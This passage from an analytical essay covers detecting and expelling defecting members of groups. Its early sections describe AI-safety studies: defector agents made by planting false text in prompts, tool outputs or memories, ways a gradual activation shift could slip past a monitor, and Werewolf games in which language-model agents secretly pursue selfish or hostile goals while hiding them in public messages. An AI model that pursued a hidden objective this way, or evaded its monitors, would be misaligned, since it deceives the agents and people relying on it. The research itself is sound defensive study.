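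What AcMAS detects depends even more on how the researchers made their defectors. They planted misleading text in agents' prompts, tool outputs or memories. In one example, three agents have to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The second agent's memory contains the false statement that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and the agent passes it on.

That agent's source is wrong, but the agent may be doing its best to answer the question, and nothing in the example requires its objective to have changed. Since the activations summarise the agent's whole context, AcMAS may be detecting the planted text or its effects on reasoning. In one set-up, the compromised agents also had a different standing instruction, to convince the others of their answer. An agent that acquired a harmful objective during training would have no planted text to detect, and Xu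 and colleagues don't report a test on such agents.

They do acknowledge that performance drops at first when agents move to a new kind of task, until the prototype includes some healthy runs from that task, and that an attacker might shift an agent's activations gradually. In synchronous groups, AcMAS updates its prototype after each round, giving 30 percent of the weight to the latest activations of agents that it didn't flag. This moving baseline has the same weakness against gradual change as the one in the previous section.

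The method also requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for models whose weights are public. A group can't use the method on members that run on someone else's servers unless the operator cooperates.

### Private reasoning and public messages

Tests of detectors that rely on planted misinformation don't show what happens when a member is given a different goal and knows it. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, and each day the surviving players debate and vote to exile someone. The six villagers include a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player.

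All eight players were language-model agents. In each game, the researchers left one player's objective unchanged, told that player to care only about its own survival, or told it to help the opposing team. They ran 30 games for each combination of four models, four roles and three objectives.

When everyone had the normal objective, the villagers won about 71 percent of games. One villager that cared only about surviving lowered the win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, although the change was statistically significant for only a few combinations. A villager that wanted the other team to win clearly lowered it in every role, by up to 57 points when that villager was the seer.

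The researchers then compared the player's private reasoning with its public messages. They used another model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar passages. The private reasoning formed groups that mostly matched the three objectives, except when the player was a werewolf, because a werewolf that wants to survive also needs its team to win. The public messages overlapped so much that it was hard to identify the objective from them.

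The difference in reasoning is striking, but each player's objective was written in its prompt, and the player may just have repeated it. An agent that learned its objective in training might reason about it less openly. The researchers also knew which objective belonged to which passage. A reviewer without those labels who found three groups of passages would still have to work out which group came from defectors.

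Secret actions also gave some information. With the model Qwen 3.5, a doctor with the normal objective protected itself 5.7 percent of the time, while one whose only objective was survival did so 38 percent of the time. In Wald's test, each act of self-protection would add ln(0.38/0.057), or 1.90, to the evidence that the doctor is selfish, so three in a row would flag it at the thresholds in the previous section. But this requires knowing how often doctors with the normal objective protect themselves, which varies by model. With Gemma 4, they did so 15.3 percent of the time, and selfish doctors did so 70.3 percent of the time.

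Public messages gave some evidence of a seer's objective. Across all models, 53 percent of a normal seer's messages revealed its role or what it had learned, compared with 37 percent for a seer that cared only about survival. This difference could show up over many games, but it is harder to detect in one game, where all the players share at most eight speaking turns a day.

Fauchard and colleagues also periodically asked the players whether anyone had abandoned its expected objective for a selfish or hostile one. Even when prompted, the players were largely unable to identify the one that had. They already expected the werewolves to deceive them, which may have made a disloyal ally harder to notice than in a group with no known opponents. They also saw only public statements and events, the evidence that changed least with a player's objective.

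## What it costs to expel healthy members

Every detector in the previous section with published error rates flagged some healthy members, so a group that expels everyone its detector flags will lose some healthy members. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right, and on how much harm is done by expelling a healthy member compared with keeping a defector.

### The expulsion rule

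Suppose a review flags a member, and let p be the probability that it is a defector. If it is one, expelling it prevents some future harm, H. If it is healthy, the group loses V, the value it would have added over the same period. On average, expulsion benefits the group only if

p × H > (1 − p) × V, that is, if p > V / (V + H)

Expelling a suspected member helps the group on average only if the probability that it is a defector exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold is 50 percent if a defector would do as much harm as a healthy member does good, 10 percent for a saboteur that would do nine times as much harm, and 75 percent for a free-rider that would do a third as much.

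Both V and H depend on what happens to the empty place. If the group can replace a member easily, V is only the resources needed to find and train the replacement. H can be negative. In the public goods game with a fixed return per token, removing a free-rider lowered the group's total by 44, so by that measure the group shouldn't expel it even if it were certain the member was free-riding.

### How often a flag is right

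Suppose 2 of a group's 100 members are defectors, and a review wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy members and misses 10 percent of defectors. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 defectors and 4.9 of the 98 healthy members. The review classifies 95 percent of the members correctly, but only 27 percent of those it flags (1.8 of 6.7) are defectors. Expelling everyone it flags is worthwhile only if a defector would do at least 2.7 times as much harm as a healthy member does good.

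With 20 defectors instead of 2, 82 percent of the same review's flags would be right. Tests of detectors often include many defectors, so a larger share of flags will be right in those tests than in a group with few defectors. In Feng and Pan's debates, three of eight agents were defectors, and about 80 percent of flags would be right at the upper end of their error rates. With the same error rates, only 12 percent would be right in a group where 2 percent of members are defectors.

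A second review of the flagged members helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the group expels only members that both reviews flag, it removes 1.62 defectors and 0.25 healthy members on average, so 87 percent of the expulsions are right. However, the share of defectors that remain in the group rises to 19 percent. The second review also needs different evidence, because reviewers who reread the same log will probably repeat the same mistake.

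Reviewing everyone again and expelling members after any single flag has the opposite effect:

| Review | Defectors before it | Healthy members before it | Defectors expelled | Healthy members expelled | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 93.1 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 88.4 | 0.018 | 4.4 | 0.4% |

The first two reviews remove nearly all the defectors. If the group holds 20 reviews, the last 18 remove about 53 healthy members and almost no defectors, leaving only 36 percent of the original healthy members. To keep 95 percent of the healthy members through 20 reviews, the group would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26 percent per review. The sequential tests described earlier avoid this problem by limiting the false-positive rate over a member's whole record.

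The table assumes that no new defectors join and that the errors are independent. If reviews instead flag a few healthy members because of a permanent trait, the first round removes all of them and later rounds remove no more healthy members. The group then loses fewer healthy members overall, but it loses everyone with that trait.

### False positives weaken the threat

The threat of expulsion can also deter defection by members the group never has to remove. Suppose a member gains u per round from belonging to the group and nothing outside it, and can gain an extra g by defecting once. After each round, the group reviews its members and expels a cooperating member with probability α and a defecting one with probability 1 − β. The discount factor is δ.

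Let W be the value of membership to someone who always cooperates. It consists of this round's u plus the discounted value of still being a member in the next round:

W = u + δ(1 − α)W, so W = u / (1 − δ(1 − α))

Defecting lowers the chance of staying from 1 − α to β, which costs the member δ(1 − α − β)W. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when

δ(1 − α − β)u / (1 − δ(1 − α)) ≥ g

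With δ = 0.95, u = 1 and β = 0.3, the threat of expulsion deters defections that gain up to 13.3 if the review never flags a healthy member. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it deters only those that gain up to 6.3.

The limit falls partly because the group now treats healthy members and defectors more alike. The gap between their chances of being expelled shrinks from 70 to 65 percentage points, which alone would lower the limit from 13.3 to 12.35. Most of the drop occurs because membership is worth less to a member that expects to lose its place sooner or later, whatever it does, so W falls from 20 to 10.3.

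The table shows the largest gain that the threat deters at other error rates:

| Miss rate | α = 0 | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.1 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 13.3 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

A stricter standard of proof can therefore deter more defection even though it lets more defectors escape. A review that misses half of all defections but flags only 1 percent of healthy members deters defections that would gain the defector up to 7.8, a higher limit than for a review that misses 30 percent and flags 5 percent.

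These numbers apply to members that value their place. A saboteur that gets nothing from membership except the chance to do damage has a u of zero, so the threat of expulsion doesn't deter it at any error rate. A member that could easily join another group also has less to lose.

### Mistakes about the act and about the person

Economists have argued about a similar question in criminal law. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) sets out the standard model, in which someone decides once whether to commit a crime worth g and risks a fine of f. The fine deters the crime if (1 − α − β)f exceeds g, where α is the probability of a wrongful conviction and β the probability of a wrongful acquittal. Equal increases in α and β therefore weaken deterrence equally. When members risk expulsion repeatedly, the loss of membership takes the place of the fine. False positives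 then do more damage than false negatives because they also reduce the value of membership.

False positives can matter more than false negatives even with a single fine, if people are risk averse. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with students in Milan, who could take 10 euros from another participant and risked a fine of 10 euros. When punishment was error-free, 29 percent stole. The share rose to 81 percent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87 percent when half the honest participants had to pay it.

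In a second study, where each student made only one choice, the shares were 75 and 92 percent. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted the starting money so that a fine hurt equally in both cases, which suggests that wrongful fines did more damage because they took participants' last euros. The overall effect of errors is less surprising, because stealing and not stealing paid the same on average without them, so any error made stealing more profitable on average.

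Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the standard model confuses two kinds of mistake. A speed camera may misread a driver's speed, which is a mistake about the act, or the police may misread a number plate and fine the wrong driver, which is a mistake about identity. Careful and speeding drivers are equally likely to receive someone else's fine, so that risk gives nobody a reason to speed.

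This argument works for fines but helps little with expulsion. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance per round of being expelled for something another member did, whether or not it has defected itself. With the other numbers unchanged, the threat deters gains of up to 6.5, barely more than the 6.3 above. The risk no longer narrows the gap between the guilty and the innocent by much, but it still shortens everyone's expected membership. Lando considers how one punishment can change the effect of another, but finds these effects small because few people are wrongly convicted of serious crimes. A group that reviews its members every round can't assume that wrongful expulsions will be as rare. Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, also reject Lando's conclusion as a general rule.

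Lando also suggests that members that can adjust their conduct by degrees may become too cautious. If speed cameras are somewhat inaccurate, for example, drivers may stay well below the limit to be safe. In a software team that flags unusual code, healthy members may stop trying unusual solutions. The false-positive rate would then fall, partly because members had stopped doing useful work that looked suspicious.

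Wrongful expulsions also make a record of expulsion less informative, as *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* (Mungan, 2017) argues about criminal records. If only 27 percent of flags are correct, most expelled members are healthy, and another group may reasonably admit them. Real defectors can then find a new group more easily too, so the threat of expulsion deters them less.

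### Punishment when nobody has defected

The expulsion rule and the threat of expulsion can conflict. Suppose the review has the error rates in the example above (α = 0.05 and β = 0.3) and members can gain 5 by defecting. The threat is then strong enough to make everyone cooperate, so every flag is wrong. Under the expulsion rule, the group should keep every flagged member, since p is 0. But if it always did so, members would notice and start defecting.

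Green and Porter (1984) analysed this problem for a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms agree to produce less to keep prices high, but each firm sees only its own output and the market price. A low price could mean that a firm has secretly produced more or that customers are buying less.

The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without an agreement for a fixed number of periods, and then cooperate again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes this costly punishment more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of punishment, the risk outweighs the gain.

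No firm overproduces in this equilibrium, and the firms all know this because they know each other's incentives. They learn from a low price only that demand was weak. They still have to punish, because a firm that expected the others to overlook low prices would overproduce.

Green and Porter give an example in which each normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of triggering ten weeks of punishment. The firms cooperate for an average of 40 weeks between punishments, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them has cheated. The numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. Green and Porter call this presumptive evidence, because their model requires strong assumptions about the industry.

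In a model where firms can't single out a suspect, punishment falls on all of them. A group that can review members individually can do less harm, but if it relies on deterrence, it still has to commit in advance to punishing members it believes are probably healthy. It should therefore judge the policy as a whole, by comparing the defection it prevents with the punishment of healthy members. The expulsion rule is better suited to members that threats don't influence, such as committed saboteurs.

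The punishment doesn't have to be permanent either. With the same error rates, suspending flagged members for ten rounds deters defection when the gain from it is at most 3.6, compared with 6.3 for expulsion. But membership is worth 14.5 to a cooperating member under suspension, compared with 10.3 under expulsion. If the gain from defecting is 3, suspension is enough, and expulsion would harm healthy members more without preventing any more defection.

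### Honest members with unusual data

In practice, healthy members that differ from the rest are often the most likely to be falsely flagged, although the discussion so far has given every healthy member the same chance. The clearest measurements of this come from federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train one AI model without sharing their data. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, a list of proposed changes to the model, and a server combines the updates.

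A malicious client can send any update, so many servers filter out updates that differ too much from the others. This works well if honest updates resemble each other, but they may not. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that a hospital's scans reflect the patients in its region, and the data on a phone reflects how its owner uses it.

Suppose nine hospitals send updates close to 1, a children's hospital sends 3 because its patients are different, and a saboteur sends 1.5. A filter that discards the update farthest from the median removes the children's hospital and keeps the saboteur. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes both errors. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports research by Touat and colleagues in which standard filters excluded honest clients with rare data, particularly from minority groups.

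The problem is worse when the training method deliberately makes some honest updates larger. In one form of fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss, a measure of how badly the current model performs on that client's data. This gives more influence to clients that the model serves poorly. But the server can't distinguish a client with a high loss from one trying to take over the model by looking at a large update alone.

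Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured whom different filters reject in this setting. They used three sets of images and one of news articles, with seven kinds of attack. Each round had ten honest clients and four malicious ones, and the filters could reject four updates. The table gives the ranges across the four datasets, in percent:

| Filter | Honest updates rejected, among the fifth with the highest loss | Malicious updates rejected |
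|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which rejects the largest updates | 22–36 | 61–69 |
| BOBA, which expects updates to be ordinary mixtures of classes | 0–6 | 14–37 |
| FUSE, their own method | 0–10 | 86–99.8 |

H-nobs mostly fails the clients that this form of training is supposed to help, rejecting up to 92 percent of their updates under the attack it handled worst. BOBA accepted those clients' updates but also let most of the attackers through.

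These filters reject updates one round at a time and don't expel clients. On one of the image datasets, H-nobs rejected 35 percent of high-loss honest updates and 63 percent of malicious ones. If a group expelled members at those rates, a high-loss client would have little reason to stay honest. By the deterrence formula above, the threat of expulsion would deter it only from gains of up to 0.7, less than one round's benefit from membership.

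Detectors can also make more errors when nobody is attacking. In tests on a standard set of images with 100 clients, none of them malicious, *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) found that the detector FLAME cleared only 57 percent of the clients and FLDetector cleared 65 percent. If a server expelled every client FLAME flagged, and the errors were independent from round to round, about 6 percent of the honest clients would remain after five rounds.

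Some filters always reject a fixed number of updates, so they discard honest ones when there are fewer malicious clients than expected. Sun and colleagues set their filter to expect four malicious clients, then reduced the actual number from four to none. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst case the share of the honest clients' fairness weighting that remained after filtering fell from 84 to 61 percent.

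A group that monitors only average accuracy would miss this loss. Rejecting a client with rare data may do little harm if the group's shared payoff is average accuracy, but it may do a lot of harm if the model has to work for every client, since nobody else may have that data.

### Ways to keep them

Most proposed remedies give the server some knowledge of how honest updates vary. FUSE uses 20 labelled examples of each class, such as cats or trucks, to calculate the update each class would produce on its own. An honest client's update should be a mixture of these with no negative weights, even if the client's loss has made the whole update larger. FUSE first rejects updates whose total scale is implausibly large compared with the median. It then uses its remaining rejections on the updates that fit such a mixture worst.

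The method assumes that each class looks alike at every client, so a client with unusual examples of a class could still have trouble. In one combination of attack and dataset, it caught no malicious updates and rejected 68 percent of the high-loss honest ones. A malicious client can also send a harmful update that looks like a plausible mixture. Sun and colleagues built such an attack, which reduced accuracy on one set of images from 82.4 to 65.6 percent.

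Many earlier methods split clients' updates into two clusters and discard the smaller one, so they discard honest updates even in rounds without an attack. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups updates that lie close together, using the distances between a few clients known to be honest to set the threshold. It then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster. If these connect an isolated update to the cluster, the server treats that update as honest too.

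This should rescue honest clients just outside the main cluster, but it could also rescue a malicious client that stays near the edge. A client with very unusual data may still be too far away for any bridge to reach, particularly if no known honest client resembles it.

Another approach is to identify why a client stands out. In *FedPCA* (2025), each client reports its loss and a score for how dispersed its data is. Clients with rare data tend to have a high loss and low dispersion, while clients with mislabelled data have a higher loss than their dispersion suggests. The server can then exclude the mislabelled data and keep the rare data. However, the clients calculate both numbers themselves, so a saboteur could report false ones, and the method seems better suited to detecting honest errors than sabotage.

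The server can also make each mistake less harmful. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives suspicious clients less influence instead of excluding them immediately, and lets them regain their standing by behaving well. This protects a client whose connection fails for a few rounds, but it also leaves a saboteur with some influence while under suspicion.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* has the server ignore a flagged client's update for that round but let the client take part in the next one, on the grounds that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

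Suppose a group has 98 healthy members and 2 defectors that attack in every one of 20 rounds. At the rates given at the start of this section, ignoring a member's update only in the rounds when it is flagged loses 98 healthy updates on average and lets 4 harmful ones through. Expelling members at their first flag loses about 766 healthy updates on average and lets 0.2 harmful ones through. Expulsion is therefore better only if one harmful update does more harm than about 177 healthy updates do good. A hidden backdoor that survives in the finished model might be that harmful, but an update that makes the model slightly less accurate for one round would not.

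## Expulsion in experiments with people, simulated populations and language models

In several laboratory experiments, people could vote members out of a public goods game. In most of them everyone saw accurate records of contributions, so the results show what expulsion can do when attribution is easy. Most of the evidence on inaccurate records comes from experiments with fines.

### Voting members out

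*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested expulsion with 128 students at Brown University. Groups of 16 played for 15 rounds. Each member received 10 tokens a round, and every contributed token returned 0.2 tokens to each member.

After every round except the last, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could vote to expel any of them. Anyone who received votes from at least half of the group moved permanently to a second group, where members played the same game with only 5 tokens each and no voting. Members paid 0.25 tokens, or about one US cent, for each vote that led to an expulsion and nothing for unsuccessful votes.

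In theory, selfish players who know that the others are selfish too would never use this power. Nobody contributes in the last round, so paying to expel someone just before it brings no benefit. Players therefore have no reason to fear the last vote, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote in turn, just as it rules out cooperation in a game with a known last round.

The students behaved very differently. Four groups first played without voting, and their contributions fell from 67 percent of their tokens in the first round to 8 percent in the last. When the same groups played again with voting, they started at 83 percent and reached almost 98 percent by round 12. Another four groups had voting from the start and contributed 87 percent in the first round, so having seen cooperation fail can't fully explain the high contributions under voting. When those groups played a second game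 with voting, every remaining member contributed all their tokens in rounds 10 to 13.

The groups expelled fewer than three members per game on average, and each expelled member was the lowest or second-lowest contributor in the round they were expelled. Average earnings were higher in all 12 games with voting than in any of the four without it, even including the earnings of expelled members.

Members stood to lose far more from expulsion than they could gain by free-riding. If everyone else contributed fully, a member that kept its 10 tokens earned 8 more that round than if it had contributed them. Expulsion reduced its earnings from 32 tokens a round to about 5, a loss of 27. A 3 percent chance of expulsion was therefore enough to make free-riding unprofitable with ten rounds left, but with one round left the chance had to be about 30 percent.

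Votes also worked as warnings. Members who received some votes, but not enough for expulsion, tended to contribute more in the next round.

A longer working paper by the same researchers, *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, estimates how much the remaining members lost when someone was expelled. The average expelled member would have contributed about 14 more tokens if they had stayed and their contributions had kept falling at the usual rate. Each remaining member therefore lost about 2.8 tokens. But the remaining members raised their average contribution by 0.86 tokens after an expulsion. In a group of 15, that gives each of them another 1.7 tokens a round, which makes up for the loss if the increase lasts two rounds.

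In the last round, when nobody could be expelled, contributions collapsed. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that cooperation declines much less at the end of experiments where players can talk to each other or where cooperators end up in the same group. They conclude that relying on threats kept members from developing trust. This fits Hugh-Jones and Reinstein's finding that contributions made under threat of exclusion are a poor guide to what a member will do later. However, groups that played a second game with voting started it with contributions at 95 percent, so the collapse did no lasting damage.

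### Smaller groups and fewer votes

A group of 16 can spare a few members more easily than a small group. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (2005), Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero tested permanent exclusion with 96 students in groups of six. Each group played ten rounds with voting on exclusion and ten without, and half of the groups started with voting. Every contributed token returned 0.6 to each member. Excluded members still received their 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

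The groups excluded 33 of the 96 students, nearly half of them after the first two rounds. After the first few rounds, the remaining members contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens. The average was still around 70 percent when excluded members were counted as contributing nothing. Without voting, contributions fell sharply.

The effect on earnings is less certain. The abstract calls the increase significant, but when the researchers compared group averages over all rounds and included the excluded members, it reached only the 7 percent level. Simple arithmetic shows why the benefit might be small. The table assumes that the remaining members contribute 80 percent:

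| Members left | Tokens earned per round, including those of excluded members | Contribution rate at which the full group would earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 185 | 80% |
| 5 | 140 | 51% |
| 4 | 105 | 29% |
| 3 | 79 | 12% |

Excluding one member therefore raises the total if the full group would have contributed less than about half of its tokens. Excluding three is worthwhile only if cooperation would otherwise have almost disappeared.

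Groups may also need to keep the power to expel. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* (2011), Lowen and Schmitt allowed only one expulsion vote, after round 5 of 15. In one version, members could also vote after round 10 to punish those who remained. Efficiency, including the costs of voting and punishment, was 58 percent without the later punishment and 57 percent with it. They conclude that expulsion may not help unless it is possible in every round.

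The prospect of later punishment also made the groups stricter. The members they expelled had contributed more than those expelled when there was no later punishment.

### Groups that choose whether to allow exclusion

*Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2020) let groups decide whether to allow exclusion. Groups of five played four phases of five rounds, with a return of 0.4 per token. Before each phase, they chose by majority vote between an ordinary game and one in which they could exclude members until the end of the phase.

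The power to exclude was free for some groups, but in others choosing it reduced everyone's tokens from 10 to 8 a round, whether or not the group excluded anyone.

The share of groups that chose exclusion rose from 30 percent in the first phase to 96 percent in the last when exclusion was free, and from 4 to 52 percent when it was costly.

In an experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, groups that could exclude members contributed about 75 percent of their tokens, compared with 41 percent for groups that could not. Removing low contributors explains only part of this difference. The members who were not excluded still contributed more than players in the game without exclusion, even after the lowest contributors in that game were left out of the comparison.

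Higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings. Members, including those who had been excluded, earned an average of 15.7 tokens a round with free exclusion, 14.1 in the ordinary game and 12.4 with costly exclusion. If a group with costly exclusion excludes one member, the other four can earn at most 12.8 tokens each, even if they contribute everything. Costly exclusion was therefore worthwhile only if it deterred almost all free-riding. Many cooperators voted for it anyway, which suggests that they also cared about fairness.

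The exclusion rule itself seems to have caused most of the effect, rather than more cooperative groups choosing it. When the researchers had other groups play the same sequences of games without a choice, those groups contributed nearly the same amounts.

A vote for exclusion was also a weak sign of how a member would behave without it. In the version with free exclusion, when groups first played with the rule, its supporters contributed 83 percent in the first round and its opponents 59 percent. In their first ordinary game, without exclusion, supporters contributed 61 percent and opponents 56 percent.

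The penalty for free-riding differed a lot between the experiments. The table assumes that everyone else contributes fully:

| Experiment | Group size | Gain from keeping all tokens for one round | Loss per round of exclusion | Average contributions with exclusion imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 27 | 90% |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 26 | 80% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, free exclusion | 5 | 6 | 10 | 73% |

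Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that contributions were lower in their experiment because exclusion had milder consequences. That is plausible, particularly since exclusions lasted four rounds at most. But severity doesn't fully explain the lower contributions, because exclusion was more costly relative to the temptation to defect in the groups of six than in the groups of 16.

### Warnings, suspensions and returning members

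A suspended member may return and cooperate. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, excluded members rejoined at the start of the next phase. They contributed more than before but still less than the others, and they were more likely than the others to be excluded. This was probably because they had not raised their contributions enough. Their reputation cannot explain it, because the group saw contributions in random order and couldn't tell which came from returning members.

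The length of an exclusion seems to matter in practice, although in standard theory it should make no difference. Kittel and Neuhofer, in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, explain that if voting is costly and exclusion shrinks the group, selfish members have no reason to vote for it, however long it lasts. Solda and Villeval (2018), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, found that members cooperated more on their return after a longer exclusion, but only if the group had not chosen the length itself. One speculative explanation is that returning members may see a long exclusion as hostile if the group chose its length, but otherwise as a rule.

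A group can also require a warning before expulsion. In *Two strikes and you are out!* (Levy, 2019), students in groups of six could assign each other disapproval points. In some groups, a member who received more than half of the possible points was excluded for the rest of the game. In others, the member received a strike that everyone could see the first time this happened, and was excluded only the second time.

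Members contributed an average of 6.25 of their 10 tokens before a strike and 7.33 after it. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, since members usually receive strikes after unusually low contributions. Groups without the warning stage contributed more overall, probably because members of groups with it had nothing to fear until they had a strike. The difference was statistically significant in the first ten rounds but not in the second ten, and there were only 11 groups across the two versions.

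The records in the experiment were always correct, so these results do not settle whether warnings are a good idea. If a healthy member's contribution had a 10 percent chance of going missing each round, a group that excludes members after one missing contribution would have a 65 percent chance of excluding that member within ten rounds. Waiting for a second missing contribution would lower the chance to 26 percent. A warning rule may therefore be better when records contain errors, even if it looks too lenient when they are perfect.

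In all these experiments, excluded members could no longer affect the group. Outside the laboratory, a former employee may still know a password, and an expelled AI agent may still have access to shared files. In such cases, expulsion takes away the member's reason to cooperate but not its ability to do harm. A free-rider might start stealing from the group once it has no share of the project to lose. The group can avoid this by revoking access first, but if it cannot, it may be safer to keep the member under supervision.

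### Fines and errors

People often fine each other for the wrong reasons even when they know exactly who contributed what. The working paper by Cinyabuguma and colleagues reports that in three earlier experiments, between a fifth and a third of fines fell on the highest contributors, often as revenge. In their own experiment, about 18 percent of the votes to expel went against members who had contributed more than average, but none of those members were expelled.

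The majority rule explains the difference. One member could impose a fine alone, but expelling someone from a group of 16 took eight votes. If each of the other 15 members independently has a 5 percent chance of voting against a high contributor, the chance of eight such votes is about one in six million.

Requiring a majority vote protects members much less against a false record. If a contribution goes missing, all 15 voters see the same zero and may all make the same mistake. If 10 percent of contributions go missing and each vote expels anyone whose record shows nothing, fewer than four of the 16 members would remain on average after 14 votes, even if everyone had always contributed. With a return of 0.2 per token, contributing benefits the group only if it has at least six members, so the expulsions would have removed the reason to cooperate. Voters who looked at each member's average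 contribution would make far fewer mistakes.

In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested how errors in the record of contributions affect fines. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, and in some groups each contribution had a 10 percent chance of being recorded as no contribution. A member who always contributed would therefore look like a free-rider in about five rounds. If all three members always contributed, at least one would look like a free-rider in 27 percent of rounds.

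With accurate records, stronger fines raised earnings, net of the cost of punishment. With inaccurate records, ordinary fines reduced earnings below the level without punishment, even in the long run. Severe fines increased cooperation just enough to cover their costs, leaving earnings about the same as without punishment.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) found that participants were willing to punish even when the information about others' contributions was worthless. With substantial noise, punishment failed to produce high contributions and left groups worse off than without it. The paper suggests that when information is poor, a high standard of proof that prevents most sanctions may be best.

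A threat can also fail because the group rarely carries it out. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that punishment did not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. The groups at Brown expelled few members because most had started contributing, and the threat still worked because low contributors had good reason to expect the others to carry it out.

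Liddell and Kruschke (2014) compared fines and exclusion in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*. Each participant played with automated players and saw both what those players intended to contribute and what they actually contributed after accidental changes. Decisions to fine depended more on the actual contribution, while decisions to exclude depended more on the intended one.

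People may therefore be more forgiving of accidents when the penalty is exclusion. That is encouraging, but the experiment showed participants the other players' intentions, which a real group has to infer. It also mainly studied how people choose penalties, so it doesn't show how a group of people who can expel each other would fare over many rounds of inaccurate records. The results on fines don't show this either, because a wrongful fine, unlike a wrongful expulsion, doesn't deprive the group of the member's future contributions.

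### Exclusion in evolving populations

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether excluding free-riders could become common. Members follow fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more spread through the population. Punishment faces two obstacles to spreading. A lone punisher among free-riders loses a lot and achieves little, and where punishers are common, contributors who leave the punishing to others earn more than the punishers.

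Sasaki and Uchida (2013) argue in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* that exclusion can overcome both obstacles, because the members who remain share the benefits among fewer people. Consider a lone contributor in the four-member game from the first section, where members have 20 tokens each and the project multiplies contributions by 1.6. Suppose that acting against a free-rider costs the contributor k tokens, and a fine takes f tokens from the free-rider:

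| What the lone contributor does | It earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Fines all three free-riders | 8 − 3k | 28 − f |
| Excludes all three and keeps the whole pot | 32 − 3k | 20 |
| Excludes all three, with a fixed return of 0.4 per token | 8 − 3k | 20 |

If the members split the pot, the excluder earns more than the free-riders as long as k is below 4, so its strategy can spread even when rare. The punisher earns more than the free-riders only if each fine is more than 20 + 3k tokens, and even then it earns less than if it had kept its tokens.

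With three contributors and one free-rider, removing the free-rider raises each contributor's earnings from 24 to 32, as in the first section, but the excluder pays k. A contributor would rather have someone else do it, but if nobody else will, it gains by excluding the free-rider as long as k is below 8. Excluders therefore have an advantage when they are rare, provided some free-riders remain. If free-riders disappear, excluding and non-excluding contributors earn the same, and excluding may slowly die out. A contributor that pays to fine a free-rider gets no such immediate benefit, because the fine does not increase its share of the pot.

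None of this holds when the return per token is fixed. Removing a free-rider then brings the others no immediate gain. All the laboratory experiments described above used a fixed return, so their groups benefited from exclusion only when it changed how the remaining members behaved.

In the model, attempts at exclusion can fail, but excluders never remove a contributor by mistake. This omission matters because excluders might gain from such mistakes. If four members each contribute 20 tokens and the group then excludes one before sharing the pot, the other three earn 42.7 each instead of 32, and the excluded member loses its contribution and gets nothing. If the group excludes that member before anyone contributes, it keeps its 20 tokens and the other three still earn 32 each.

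The timing of exclusion therefore affects members' motives as well as their payoffs. If a group decides whom to expel after the work is done but before sharing the proceeds, its members have a reason to make false accusations. The group can remove that reason by paying expelled members for work they have already done, or by deciding on membership before each project begins.

### Groups of language models

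The best-known public goods experiments with language models involve sanctions rather than expulsion. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the models repeatedly chose between an institution that let members reward and punish each other and one that didn't, then decided how much to contribute. Some conventional models kept contributions high, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, often free-rode.

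Better reasoning therefore does not guarantee cooperation, even when sanctions are available. But a model that avoids the institution with sanctions does so by choice, and the others have not expelled it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

The Werewolf games that Fauchard and colleagues ran, described earlier, include expulsion by vote. But unlike the students at Brown, who could see exactly who had contributed what, the Werewolf players were largely unable to tell which ally had a changed objective, and voters can't reliably expel a defector they don't recognise.

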